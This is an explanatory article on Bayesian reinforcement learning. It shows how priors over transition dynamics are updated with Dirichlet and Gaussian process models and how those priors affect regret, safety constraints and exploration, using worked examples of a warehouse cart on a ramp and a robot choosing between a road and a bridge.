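# Priors over transition dynamics in Bayesian reinforcement learning: effects on regret and safety

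## What is a prior over transition dynamics?

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a program or a robot learns how to act by trying actions, observing what happens and what reward follows, and adjusting. In the Bayesian version, the agent starts with a probability distribution over the ways its environment might respond to its actions, and updates it by Bayes' rule as it observes more. The starting distribution is the prior over transition dynamics.

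A designer can put knowledge into a prior, which helps only if that knowledge is correct. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of an online shop that does not know how customers will react to its product suggestions, but can assume from the start that a customer who has just put one brand in the cart will probably prefer more of the same brand. Vlassis, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, in a book chapter also titled *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such knowledge can also help an agent avoid catastrophes that it would otherwise have to learn about by repeated trials.

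### A small decision problem

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition dynamics P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the current state and action. Given these, the probability does not depend on earlier states or actions.

Suppose a warehouse cart has four time steps to carry goods from a dock to a shelf and unload them. At the dock, it can choose a ramp or a corridor. The ramp takes one step and works with probability p. If it fails, the cart slides into a ditch and stays there until staff lift it out after the fourth step. The corridor takes two steps and never fails. Each step spent unloading at the shelf earns a reward of 1, so a successful ramp trip earns 3, a corridor trip earns 2 and a fall earns 0.

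One run of four steps is an episode, and its length, four, is the horizon H. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average from a given starting state:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁) | s₀ = s ]

From the dock, the ramp has value 3p and the corridor has value 2, so the ramp is better when p exceeds 2/3. These values count reward over a fixed horizon. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, also describe problems without an end, in which the agent maximises either a sum that discounts later rewards or the long-run average reward per step.

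An agent that knows p can compute its best policy before it acts, and it needs no memory because the current state and the number of steps left determine the best action. An agent that does not know p has no single expected reward to maximise, because each value of p implies a different one. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) calls the problem ill-posed for this reason. A prior makes the problem well-posed by giving each candidate MDP a weight, so that the agent can maximise the weighted average of the expected rewards. The policy then has to be adaptive, meaning that its choices may depend on everything the agent has seen so far, and the number of such policies grows exponentially with the horizon.

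### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Write θ for one complete candidate for the transition dynamics and h for the history of states and actions so far. The prior p(θ) is the weight of that candidate before any data. The likelihood p(h | θ) is the probability that θ gives to the observed transitions under the actions the agent took. The posterior p(θ | h) is the weight after the data, and Bayes' rule connects them:

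p(θ | h) = p(h | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(h | θ′) p(θ′) dθ′

The denominator only makes the weights add up to one.

Suppose the ramp is either dry, in which case the cart climbs it with probability p = 0.9, or oily, in which case p = 0.3, and the agent gives each possibility a prior weight of one half. After one successful trip up the ramp, the weight on "dry" is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If the cart falls instead, the weight is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125. Any number of trips through the corridor would leave the weights at one half each, because both candidates predict the same outcome there, so what the agent can learn depends on which actions it takes.

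One of the simplest priors is a short list of candidate transition models with a weight on each. Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, studied this kind, which he called a "multi-matrix" process. He also studied a kind he thought more appealing, in which the transition probabilities are random variables that can take any value between 0 and 1. Most later work uses the second kind, with Dirichlet priors for finitely many states and Gaussian processes for continuous ones.

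### Not knowing the odds, and the odds themselves

Under the even prior, the chance that the ramp works on the first trip is (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6, the same as for a ramp known to work 60% of the time. After one success, the chance that the uncertain ramp works again rises to 75%, while the known ramp's chance stays at 60%. The probability of two successes in a row is therefore 0.45 for the uncertain ramp and 0.36 for the known one.

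A trip's outcome is uncertain partly because the environment is random and partly because the agent does not know which dynamics are true. Data can remove only the second kind of uncertainty. The variance of the first trip's outcome (1 for success, 0 for a fall) is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Of this, 0.15 is the average variance within the two candidate dynamics, and 0.09 comes from the difference between them. Enough trips up the ramp reduce the second part to zero. The first part becomes 0.09 if the ramp is dry and 0.21 if it is oily, and more experience does not reduce it further.

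In *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, Bellman and Kalaba (1959) drew the same distinction by ranking control problems. Deterministic processes are at level zero, processes with random effects of known distribution are at level one, and processes with random effects of fixed but unknown distribution are at level two. In their example, a controller tries to keep a quantity small while random shocks, each either 1 or 0, push it upwards. The problem is at level one if the controller knows the probability that a shock is 1. If it has only a prior over that probability, the problem is at level two, and the controller must track its current state of information as well as the physical state.

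A prior of this sort describes uncertainty about fixed dynamics, so it does not cover a ramp that is dry on some days and oily on others.

### Two readings of the same distribution

Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish two possible sources for a probability like the one-half in the even prior. The agent or its designer may have chosen it to express a subjective belief about which MDP is likely. Alternatively, it may describe the world, where some process draws the environment at random and half of all warehouses have oily ramps.

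Much of the literature moves between these readings without comment. Bellman and Kalaba explicitly equated the two by assuming that, until more is known, "we regard" the initial estimate "as the actual distribution". Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, defined the best way to learn with respect to a distribution of environments "that the agent is likely to encounter", which sounds more like the factual reading. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) treats the unknown MDP as a random variable and averages performance over the prior.

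The subjective reading is enough for choosing actions, because an agent can maximise expected reward under its beliefs even if warehouses are not actually drawn from a distribution. But a typical guarantee in this field bounds the agent's average loss over environments drawn from the prior, so the prior also determines which environments count and by how much. If the warehouses the agent visits really are drawn from its prior, the reward it expects is the reward it will get on average. Otherwise, the guarantee still holds under the agent's beliefs, but those beliefs may have little to do with the warehouses it visits.

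An agent with a prior weight of 0.9 on a dry ramp, for instance, estimates the chance of success at 0.84 and the value of the ramp at 2.52, so it takes the ramp. If half of all ramps are in fact oily, its average reward is 1.8, less than it would have earned by taking the corridor. This agent's prior is misspecified, a term that covers any prior that differs from the distribution the environment was drawn from, or that gives the true dynamics too little weight or none.

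### Three ways to measure lost reward

Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than a better-informed agent would, and definitions differ in what the better-informed agent knows. In the notation of Kleine Buening and colleagues, U(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in a single MDP μ, and U(π, β) is its average when μ has distribution β. A star marks the highest value any policy can reach.

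The regret in a fixed MDP compares the agent with a rival that knows the true dynamics:

R(π, μ) = U⋆(μ) − U(π, μ)

Regret over many episodes is the sum of the losses in each episode. It is defined for a single environment, and a prior affects it only through the behaviour of an agent that uses one.

Bayesian regret is the average of that quantity over environments:

L(π, β) = E[ R(π, μ) ], where μ has distribution β

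The regret relative to the Bayes-optimal policy has a weaker rival, one that knows the distribution β but not which MDP came out of it:

R(π, β) = U⋆(β) − U(π, β)

The policy that attains U⋆(β) is the Bayes-optimal policy. It accounts for both the reward an action earns and what the agent learns from it. With an even prior and one delivery to make, the agent takes the corridor, where the expected reward is 2, against 1.8 for the ramp. With three deliveries, it starts with the ramp. The expected total is then about 6.18, against 6 for three corridor trips, because the agent can use the outcome of the first delivery to make better choices in the other two.

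For a single delivery under the even prior, the figures are as follows.

| | Ramp | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the ramp is dry | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Value if the ramp is oily | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Regret if the ramp is dry | 0 | 0.7 |
| Regret if the ramp is oily | 1.1 | 0 |
| Bayesian regret | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Regret relative to the Bayes-optimal policy | 0.20 | 0 |

Even the Bayes-optimal policy has a Bayesian regret of 0.35 because it doesn't know whether the ramp is oily, so no policy can avoid this part. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) notes that a Bayes-optimal policy cannot on average beat the policy that knows the model, and that the two can perform equally well, for example when the prior puts all its weight on the true model. The remaining 0.20 of the ramp's Bayesian regret is avoidable. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any policy's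 Bayesian regret equals that of the Bayes-optimal policy plus the policy's regret relative to it. They use this second, avoidable term to measure the harm from a misspecified prior. They take the policy that is Bayes-optimal for the wrong prior β₀ and compute the term under the actual distribution β. The agent that was 90% sure of a dry ramp loses this 0.20 per delivery when half the ramps are oily, if each delivery is in a new warehouse and the agent carries nothing over from earlier ones.

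A Bayesian regret guarantee under the agent's prior β₀ can fail under the true distribution β. Under its prior, the overconfident agent has a Bayesian regret of only 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11 when it takes the ramp. The true figure is 0.55, because oily ramps are five times as common as the agent believes. In general, the true Bayesian regret can be as large as the believed regret multiplied by the largest ratio β(μ)/β₀(μ) over all MDPs. If β₀ gives no weight to an MDP that has some weight under β, that ratio is infinite and the believed regret puts no limit on the true regret.

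Bounding the regret in every MDP separately avoids the assumption that the prior is correct. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for a given policy, the largest regret in any single MDP equals the largest Bayesian regret under any prior. Bayesian regret is an average over MDPs, so it cannot exceed the regret in the worst MDP, and it equals that regret when the prior puts all its weight there. A bound that holds for all priors is therefore as demanding as a worst-case bound, and it makes no use of knowledge about which environments are common.

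### Costs and constraints

Regret has no separate place for harm. The cart in the ditch earns nothing, but it may also be damaged or hurt someone, and a designer may not want to trade that against faster deliveries. A constrained MDP keeps the two apart. It adds a cost to the reward, and the agent maximises expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost:

maximise U(π, μ) subject to C(π, μ) ≤ d

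Here C(π, μ) is the expected total cost of the policy in an episode and d is the cost threshold. There can be several such constraints. (Belomestny and colleagues write them as lower limits on additional rewards, which comes to the same thing with the sign reversed.)

A policy violates the constraint if its expected cost exceeds the threshold, and the size of the violation is the excess, C(π, μ) − d. Suppose a fall into the ditch has cost 1 and the threshold is 0.25. Taking a dry ramp has an expected cost of 0.1, which is allowed, while taking an oily one has an expected cost of 0.7, which violates the constraint by 0.45. Because the constraint limits expected cost, whether a policy violates it doesn't depend on whether the cart actually falls.

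An agent that does not know the dynamics cannot compute C(π, μ), but it can compute the average cost under its prior. Under the even prior the average is 0.4, so the ramp is ruled out. Under the prior with a weight of 0.9 on a dry ramp, the average is 0.16, so the ramp is allowed. It would be allowed even if that prior were exactly right and one ramp in ten were oily, and in the warehouses with oily ramps the cart would still exceed the threshold by 0.45. A correct prior is therefore not sufficient for safety in each environment, and it matters a lot whether a method guarantees the constraint on average over the prior or under the true dynamics.

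### Origins

Vlassis and colleagues call Bayesian reinforcement learning "perhaps the oldest form of reinforcement learning". In the 1950s and 1960s it was studied in operations research and control theory, under names such as adaptive control and dual control. After Bellman and Kalaba's work, Silver and others extended the approach to problems with many states and unknown transition probabilities, and J. J. Martin's 1967 book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* collected the results. The main obstacle was computation, and Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, describe calculating Bayes-optimal policies as intractable in general. Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed posterior sampling, which needs much less computation. The agent draws one model from the posterior at the start of each trial and acts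 as if it were true. Duff's 2002 thesis kept the full Bayesian formulation, an MDP over "hyperstates" that combine the physical state with the agent's current information. The number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon, so Duff approximated the solution by simulation. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved a bound on the expected regret of posterior sampling that grows roughly with the square root of time.

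## How does Bayes' rule update the prior?

The warehouse ramp was either dry or oily, so the agent needed only two weights. When a transition probability can be any number between 0 and 1, the agent needs a distribution over that range. A Dirichlet prior is popular for this because the agent can update it by counting observed transitions.

### The Dirichlet update

Take one state s and one action a, and suppose there are N possible next states. Write q_j for the unknown probability of next state j, so that the N probabilities add up to one. A Dirichlet prior has a positive parameter α_j for each next state, and its density is

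p(q) ∝ q₁^(α₁ − 1) × q₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × q_N^(α_N − 1)

where ∝ hides a constant that makes the total probability one. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the update in a few lines. If the agent takes the action and lands in state k, the likelihood of that transition is q_k. Multiplying the density by q_k raises the exponent of q_k by one and leaves the other exponents alone. The posterior is therefore another Dirichlet distribution, with α_k + 1 in place of α_k. After n transitions, of which c_j led to state j, the parameters are α_j + c_j.

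The parameters act like transitions that the agent had already seen before it started, hence the name pseudo-counts. Write α₀ for their total. The posterior mean of q_j, which is also the probability that the next transition leads to state j, is

m_j = (α_j + c_j) / (α₀ + n)

Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, write the same quantity as a weighted average of the observed frequency and the prior mean:

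m_j = (1 − ε) × c_j/n + ε × α_j/α₀, with ε = α₀ / (α₀ + n)

The weight ε on the prior mean is one half when the agent has seen as many real transitions as the prior has pseudo-counts, and it shrinks towards zero after that. The posterior variance is

Var(q_j) = m_j (1 − m_j) / (α₀ + n + 1)

so with a lot of data the standard deviation falls roughly as one over the square root of n.

A Dirichlet prior has a mean, α_j/α₀, and a concentration, α₀, which a designer can set separately. Multiplying every parameter by ten leaves the mean unchanged, but the agent then needs ten times as much data to move its estimate by the same amount.

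### A road and a bridge

Suppose a robot makes 100 trips and chooses a road or a bridge for each one. The road always gives a reward of 0.6. The bridge gives 1 if it holds and 0 if it fails, and it fails with an unknown probability p. Staff restore the bridge to its earlier condition after each failure, so p stays the same. The bridge gives a higher average reward than the road if p is below 0.4. A safety rule allows the bridge only if p is at most 0.1, so if p is above 0.1 but below 0.4, the robot can't use the route with the higher average reward.

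With two outcomes the Dirichlet prior is a Beta prior. Write Beta(f, s) for a prior with f pseudo-counts for failures and s for successes. The robot crosses the bridge four times and it fails once. Three robots with different priors end up in very different places:

| Prior | Prior mean of p | Total pseudo-count | Posterior | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Probability that p ≤ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
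| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 2 | Beta(2, 4) | 1/3 | 0.178 | 8% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 0.05 | 20 | Beta(2, 22) | 1/12 | 0.055 | 68% |
| Beta(40, 40) | 0.50 | 80 | Beta(41, 43) | about 0.49 | 0.054 | almost 0 |

The first and third robots began with the same mean but now reach different conclusions about whether the bridge gives more reward than the road. The second robot's expected failure rate satisfies the safety rule, but the robot still assigns a probability of about 32% to a rate that breaks it. How the robot should act on such a belief depends on what it might still learn.

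A firm prior takes longer to correct. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.05 and failures occur at exactly that rate. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the posterior mean falls to 0.1 after 16 crossings. Starting from Beta(40, 40), it takes 640 crossings, over six times as many as the robot has. The second prior takes 40 times as many crossings because it has 40 times as many pseudo-counts.

The strength of the prior matters much less when data are plentiful. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Simão and colleagues, 2022) keeps a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability and updates each bound by the same kind of weighted average. On a slippery grid of 100 squares, prior strengths from 5–15 to 40–50 made little difference to performance, but the runs went up to a million trajectories and the range of strengths was modest.

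Data can also make the agent less sure. Under Beta(1, 19), the standard deviation rises from 0.048 before the crossings to 0.055 after them, because one failure in four is well above the prior mean of one in twenty. Some methods plan with the posterior mode, the most probable value, instead of the mean. Suilen and colleagues give the formula for the mode as (α_j − 1)/(α₀ − N), using the updated parameters. For the first robot the mode is 1/4, exactly the observed frequency, so a planner that uses the mode treats Beta(1, 1) as no information, while one that uses the mean treats it as one failure and one success.

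The estimate depends only on how many times the bridge has held and failed, not on the order. If the bridge holds 50 times and then fails 10 times in a row, the first robot estimates the chance of failure as 11/62, or about 0.18. A person would probably conclude that something had broken, but the robot can't because its prior assumes fixed dynamics.

### When there are many next states

Pseudo-counts add up across next states, so a prior that looks weak can be very slow to change. Suppose an action could lead to any of 1,000 states and the designer gives each a parameter of 1, for a total pseudo-count of 1,000. If the action always leads to the same state, then after 100 transitions the agent gives that state a probability of 101/1,100, or about 9%. With a parameter of 0.001 for each state, the prior mean is the same but the total pseudo-count is 1, and the estimate after the same 100 transitions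 is about 99%.

Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013) point out in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, which dates from 1999, that in most reinforcement learning problems only a few states can follow from a given action. They use a prior developed by Friedman and Singer that also represents uncertainty about which next states are possible. It starts with a distribution over the number of possible next states and gives equal probability to all sets of the same size. The agent then predicts almost as if only the outcomes it has seen could occur, but reserves some probability, which depends on the data, for a new one. The update still needs little more than the counts.

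### Independent and correlated priors

An MDP has a separate set of transition probabilities for every state-action pair. The simplest prior gives each pair its own independent Dirichlet distribution. This prior is still common; *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses it, for example. Dearden and colleagues prove that the distributions remain independent after updating, so learning becomes "a collection of unrelated local learning problems". The prior is a product with one factor per pair, and the likelihood of a transition involves only the pair where it happened, so Bayes' rule changes only that pair's factor.

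Using independent priors simplifies the computation but discards a lot of information. Suppose there is a second bridge, built by the same firm in the same year, and the robot starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior on each bridge's failure rate. After one failure in four crossings of the first bridge, the estimate for the second remains 1/2 if the priors are independent. If the prior assumes that both bridges have the same failure rate, the estimate for each drops to 1/3. If the designer gives equal weight to independent rates and a shared rate, the estimate for the second bridge is 5/12. Crossings of the first bridge don't change those weights, because their results are equally likely under both possibilities.

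*Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012) calls the independent version a "flat" prior and considers it appropriate only under the strong assumption that the pairs are unrelated. It mentions priors in which several actions share one transition model, and others that let the algorithm learn such groups from data. A prior can also connect actions through a hidden quantity that influences all of them. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) does this for problems without states, where each action has an unknown reward. The actions are independent given the hidden quantity, but the agent doesn't know that quantity, so evidence about one action is also evidence about it and therefore about all the other actions.

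In *Correlation Priors for Reinforcement Learning*, Alt, Šošić and Koeppl (2019) use a prior in which the more similar two states are, the more data from one informs the estimate for the other. They start from Gaussian variables, which are easy to correlate, and convert them into probabilities. One variable sets the probability of the first possible next state, another sets the second state's share of the remaining probability, and so on. The correlation between the variables for two different states falls with the distance between those states. This prior is not conjugate, meaning that the posterior has a different form from the prior, so the agent can't update it just by counting transitions and has to approximate the posterior. The correlated model predicted better than models that ignore correlation, even with a tenth of the data, as one would hope, since the test problems were chosen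 to have this correlation structure.

Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse posterior sampling under the most general kind of prior, where "observing one component may update beliefs about any other". They assume that the agent can sample from the exact posterior, but acknowledge that computing it may be difficult for a general prior.

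A correlated prior can also generalize wrongly. If the robot crosses the first bridge 50 times without a failure, the prior with a shared failure rate gives the second bridge an estimated failure rate of 1/52, well within the safety rule, even though the robot has never crossed it. If the second bridge is rotten, the robot would have been better off with the wasteful independent prior.

### Gaussian processes for continuous dynamics

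When states and actions are continuous, the agent almost never visits the same pair twice, and counting is useless. It needs a prior under which nearby points inform each other. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the dynamics as

x_t₊₁ = f(x_t, a_t) + w_t

where f is an unknown function and w_t is Gaussian noise with variance σ_w². Write z for a state and action together. A Gaussian process prior over f has a mean function μ(z), the designer's best guess at the dynamics, and a kernel k(z, z′), which sets how strongly the values of f at two points are correlated. If the state has several coordinates, each one gets its own Gaussian process.

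Consider a single observation first. The robot tries the point z₁ and observes the outcome y. The posterior mean and variance at any other point z are

μ₁(z) = μ(z) + k(z, z₁) / (k(z₁, z₁) + σ_w²) × (y − μ(z₁))

σ₁²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, z₁)² / (k(z₁, z₁) + σ_w²)

Suppose the kernel between any point and itself is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. The prior mean for the speed after a certain push is 2 metres per second, and the robot measures 3. The predicted speed there rises by 0.8, to 2.8, and the variance falls from 1 to 0.2. At a point whose kernel value with the measured point is 0.5, the prediction rises by 0.4 and the variance falls to 0.8, and where that value is zero, the prediction and variance stay the same.

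With n observations the formulas have the same shape:

μ_n(z) = μ(z) + k_n(z)ᵀ (K_n + σ_w² I)⁻¹ (y − μ(Z))

σ_n²(z) = k(z, z) − k_n(z)ᵀ (K_n + σ_w² I)⁻¹ k_n(z)

Here k_n(z) is the vector of kernel values between z and each observed point, K_n is the matrix of kernel values between every two observed points, I is the identity matrix, and y − μ(Z) is the vector of the prior mean's errors at the observed points.

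The observed outcomes y appear in the posterior mean but not in the variance, so the variance of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel shrinks with every observation, however badly the observations fit its predictions. In the Beta(1, 19) example, the variance rose after the robot observed an unexpected outcome on the bridge. If the kernel assigns too much similarity to distant points, the variance at points far from the data will be too small, and unexpected outcomes elsewhere will not increase it.

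### The confidence band and the RKHS norm

To use such a model where safety matters, one wants a band around the mean that contains the true function everywhere. Vignola and colleagues use a known result of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all points, all coordinates and all episodes,

|μ_n(z) − f(z)| ≤ β_n σ_n(z), with β_n = B + √( 2 (γ_n + 1 + ln(d/δ)) )

Here d is the number of state coordinates, and γ_n is the most the agent could have learned about f from the data so far. B is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of f − μ, the difference between the true dynamics and the prior mean.

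RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions that can be built by adding up copies of a given kernel centred at different points. The norm measures how large and how jagged a function is relative to the kernel. *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (2021) describes it as a measure of how "well-behaved" a function is. For example, if the kernel value between two points is 0.9, the outcomes at both are expected to be almost the same under the prior. A function that equals 1 at both points can then have a norm as low as about 1.03, while one that equals 1 at the first point and −1 at the second must have a norm of at least 4.47. The bound B therefore assumes that the true function does not differ too much from the designer's guess, or bend too sharply away from it. Before there are any data, it implies that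 f(z) lies within B√k(z, z) of the prior mean.

The bound also limits how improbable the true function f can be under the prior. Vignola and colleagues calculate how many functions one must draw from the prior before at least one is probably close to f. This number grows roughly as exp(B²/2) for each coordinate, so raising B from 1 to 3 multiplies it by about 55 per coordinate.

This kind of band gives a different guarantee from the posterior. If f were really drawn from the Gaussian process, the interval two standard deviations either side of the mean would cover the true value at a given point about 95% of the time. The band with β_n has to hold at every point at once, for a single fixed function that was not drawn from any distribution. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that, as far as they know, all earlier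 implementations of SafeOpt, a popular family of algorithms that try only settings they classify as safe, replaced the proper factor with a convenient number, usually 2. This loses the guarantee. With δ = 0.05 and one coordinate, the formula above gives at least 2.8, even with no data and B = 0.

They also propose a valid factor that is easy to compute and, in experiments, gives bands only slightly wider than those from the usual shortcuts. It still needs B, and they know of no way to derive B from the knowledge that engineers typically have. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that a bound that is too high makes the algorithm overly cautious, while one that is too low may lead it to try something unsafe. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), 1,338 of 10,000 runs failed in an experiment with an invalid bound, while a very conservative bound can leave the algorithm with nothing more it is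 allowed to explore.

Estimating B from data is hard because finitely many observations give only a lower bound on the norm, as Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*. One can compute the norm of the smoothest function through the observed points, but the true function may vary much more between them. Their method computes this norm for denser and denser sets of points and extrapolates the trend. It assumes that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, and that one can sample it safely and without noise, which a robot cannot do while it is still learning which actions are safe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves that its estimate stays above the true norm with a stated probability, but it assumes that certain samples come from the same probability space.

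### What updating cannot do

With an independent prior, the agent learns nothing about a state-action pair it never tries, just as the warehouse cart learned nothing about the ramp from its trips through the corridor. A wrong belief can therefore persist because the agent stops collecting the data that would correct it.

Updating also cannot give positive probability to dynamics that have zero probability under the prior, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old weight of zero by the likelihood. A Beta prior with positive parameters avoids this problem for p because it assigns some density to every failure rate between 0 and 1. But it still rules out any outcome not included in the model. If the bridge tilts and strands the robot halfway, and the model omits that outcome, every candidate failure rate gives the event probability zero. The denominator in Bayes' rule is then zero, and the posterior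 is undefined. Dearden and colleagues explicitly assume that the sets of possible states, actions and rewards are fixed in advance.

A prior over a short list of candidate models is more likely to leave out the true dynamics. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) trains N neural networks as models of continuous dynamics and gives each a starting weight of 1/N. After every step, it multiplies each network's weight by the probability that network gave to the observed transition. The update can shift weight only among these N networks, and a weight that reaches zero stays at zero.

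If the true dynamics are outside the support of the prior, the posterior still concentrates on the models under which the observed experience is most probable, as Dearden and colleagues describe. Suppose the robot considers only two failure rates, 0.08 and 0.4, with equal weight, and the true rate is 0.15. After 100 crossings with 15 failures, the odds in favour of 0.08 are about 197,000 to 1. The robot is now practically certain, wrongly, that the bridge satisfies the safety rule, and more crossings will only make it more certain.

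The closest model in this sense is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is the average difference between the log probabilities that the true distribution and the model assign to an outcome, with outcomes drawn from the true distribution. Its parameter need not be numerically closest to the true value. With a true failure rate of 0.05 and candidates 0.001 and 0.15, the posterior settles on 0.15, even though 0.05 is nearer to 0.001. Failures are so improbable under the lower rate that a few of them are enough to make its posterior probability small.

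A designer can't tell from the weights alone whether all the candidates are poor, and has to check separately whether even the best one predicts the data well. Gaussian processes allow such a check. Wenzel and colleagues note that if the true function lies outside the kernel's space altogether, the norms of the functions fitted to noise-free data grow without limit as the points get denser, which is easy to detect.

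### A Dirichlet prior as a shorter horizon

Many agents plan as if the posterior mean were the true dynamics. Rathnam and colleagues prove that under some conditions this has the same effect on the policy as giving less weight to future rewards. Their result applies to infinite-horizon problems in which the agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, for a discount factor γ below 1.

Suppose that the prior mean is the same distribution over next states, v, for every state-action pair, and that the weight ε on it is also the same everywhere. Write T for the observed frequencies and V(s′) for the value of the best policy from s′. The value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards is then

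Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ(1 − ε) Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + γε Σ v(s′) V(s′)

The last term does not depend on s or a, so it adds the same constant to the reward of every action in every state. Dropping it does not change which policy is best, and leaves the equation for an agent that believes the raw frequencies T and uses the smaller discount factor (1 − ε)γ. The agent plans as if every step had a probability ε of moving it to a random state, whatever it did, and its actions affected the future only until that happened.

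The effect can be large. With ten states, a parameter of 1 for each, 20 observations of every pair and γ = 0.99, the weight ε is 10/30, and the agent behaves as if its discount factor were 0.66. This shortens its planning horizon from about 100 steps to about three. A designer who chose the uniform prior to express ignorance has unintentionally made the agent short-sighted. With more data, ε shrinks and the horizon lengthens.

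The equivalence needs the same ε everywhere, so with fixed pseudo-counts it holds exactly only if the agent has tried every pair equally often. Read in the other direction, it reveals something odd about the common practice of planning with a lower discount factor γ_p when data are scarce. The prior that would have the same effect has a total pseudo-count of

α₀ = n (γ − γ_p) / γ_p

for a pair with n observations. With γ = 0.99 and γ_p = 0.66, a pair that the agent has tried 1,000 times gets 500 pseudo-counts and a pair that it has tried 10 times gets 5. The implied prior is firmest where the agent has the most data and needs a prior least.

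An earlier paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023), compared the two approaches on three small standard problems with unevenly distributed data. A uniform prior with the same pseudo-count for every pair led to better policies than a lower discount factor across a range of strengths. In one of the problems, River Swim, an agent can swim left towards a small reward or right, against the current, towards a larger one. The paper also tested a prior for this problem under which the "left" action always moves the agent left and the "right" action always moves it right. This prior is not quite accurate, because the current sometimes stops the agent from moving right, but it lost less reward than either of the methods that treat all actions alike. The theorem does not cover this prior, because its mean depends on the action, so the prior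 does not simply shorten the agent's horizon.

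## How does the prior shape exploration?

The robot that chooses between the road and the bridge can learn the bridge's failure rate only by crossing it. Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, a crossing has an expected reward of 0.5, while the road gives 0.6, so the robot gives up 0.1 in expected reward on its first crossing. The crossing may still be worthwhile, because a robot that finds the bridge reliable can use it on all its remaining trips. The prior determines how much probability the robot assigns to the bridge being reliable, and how much one crossing will change that belief.

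### The belief as part of the state

The agent can use Bayes' rule to compute how each possible observation would change its belief, and it can compute the probability of each observation from its current belief. It can therefore treat its belief as part of the state. This turns an MDP with unknown dynamics into a larger one with known dynamics, called the Bayes-adaptive MDP.

With Dirichlet priors, the belief is a table α that holds the pseudo-counts plus the observed transitions. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, give the Bellman equation for an agent with H steps left:

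V_H(s, α) = max over a of { r(s, a) + Σ_s′ [ α(s, a, s′) / α₀(s, a) ] × V_H₋₁(s′, α′) }

Here α₀(s, a) is the total count for the pair, α′ is the same table with one more count for the transition to s′, and V₀ is zero. The Bayes-optimal policy takes the action that attains the maximum. The equation has no separate reward for exploring, so information matters only because the agent will choose later actions with α′ instead of α.

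For a robot with n trips left, f counts of failure and s counts of success, the equation becomes

V_n(f, s) = max{ 0.6 + V_n₋₁(f, s), s/(f + s) × [1 + V_n₋₁(f, s + 1)] + f/(f + s) × V_n₋₁(f + 1, s) }

Under Beta(1, 1), what the robot learns from a first crossing adds 0.033 to its expected later reward if it has two trips, 0.083 if it has three and 0.133 if it has four. The expected reward from the crossing itself is 0.1 lower than from the road, so the robot should take the road if it has two or three trips but start with the bridge if it has four. Under Beta(40, 40) it should never cross, even with 100 trips. Knowing the exact failure rate from the start would add only about 0.08 to its expected total reward over those trips, because the prior makes it so unlikely that the bridge is better than the road.

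A Bayes-optimal agent may therefore never find the best policy, as Kolter and Ng point out. If the robot has four trips and the first crossing fails, it takes the road for the other three, even if the true failure rate is only 0.05. More exploration might have shown that the bridge was better, but under the robot's belief, the expected loss from exploring outweighed the expected gain over the remaining trips.

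A computer can solve the bridge problem exactly, because 100 trips lead to only 5,151 different pairs of counts. Kolter and Ng note that bandits, which have a single state and several actions of unknown reward, are an exception in that they can also be solved exactly. With ten states, four actions and 20 steps, there are 40²⁰, or about 10³², possible sequences of actions and outcomes. Sequences with the same counts give the same belief, but even if every reordering were possible, more than 10¹³ beliefs would remain. *EUBRL* (2025) adds that the agent has to recompute its belief every time it encounters a new state. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) proposes merging beliefs to make the problem smaller, though this loses some reward.

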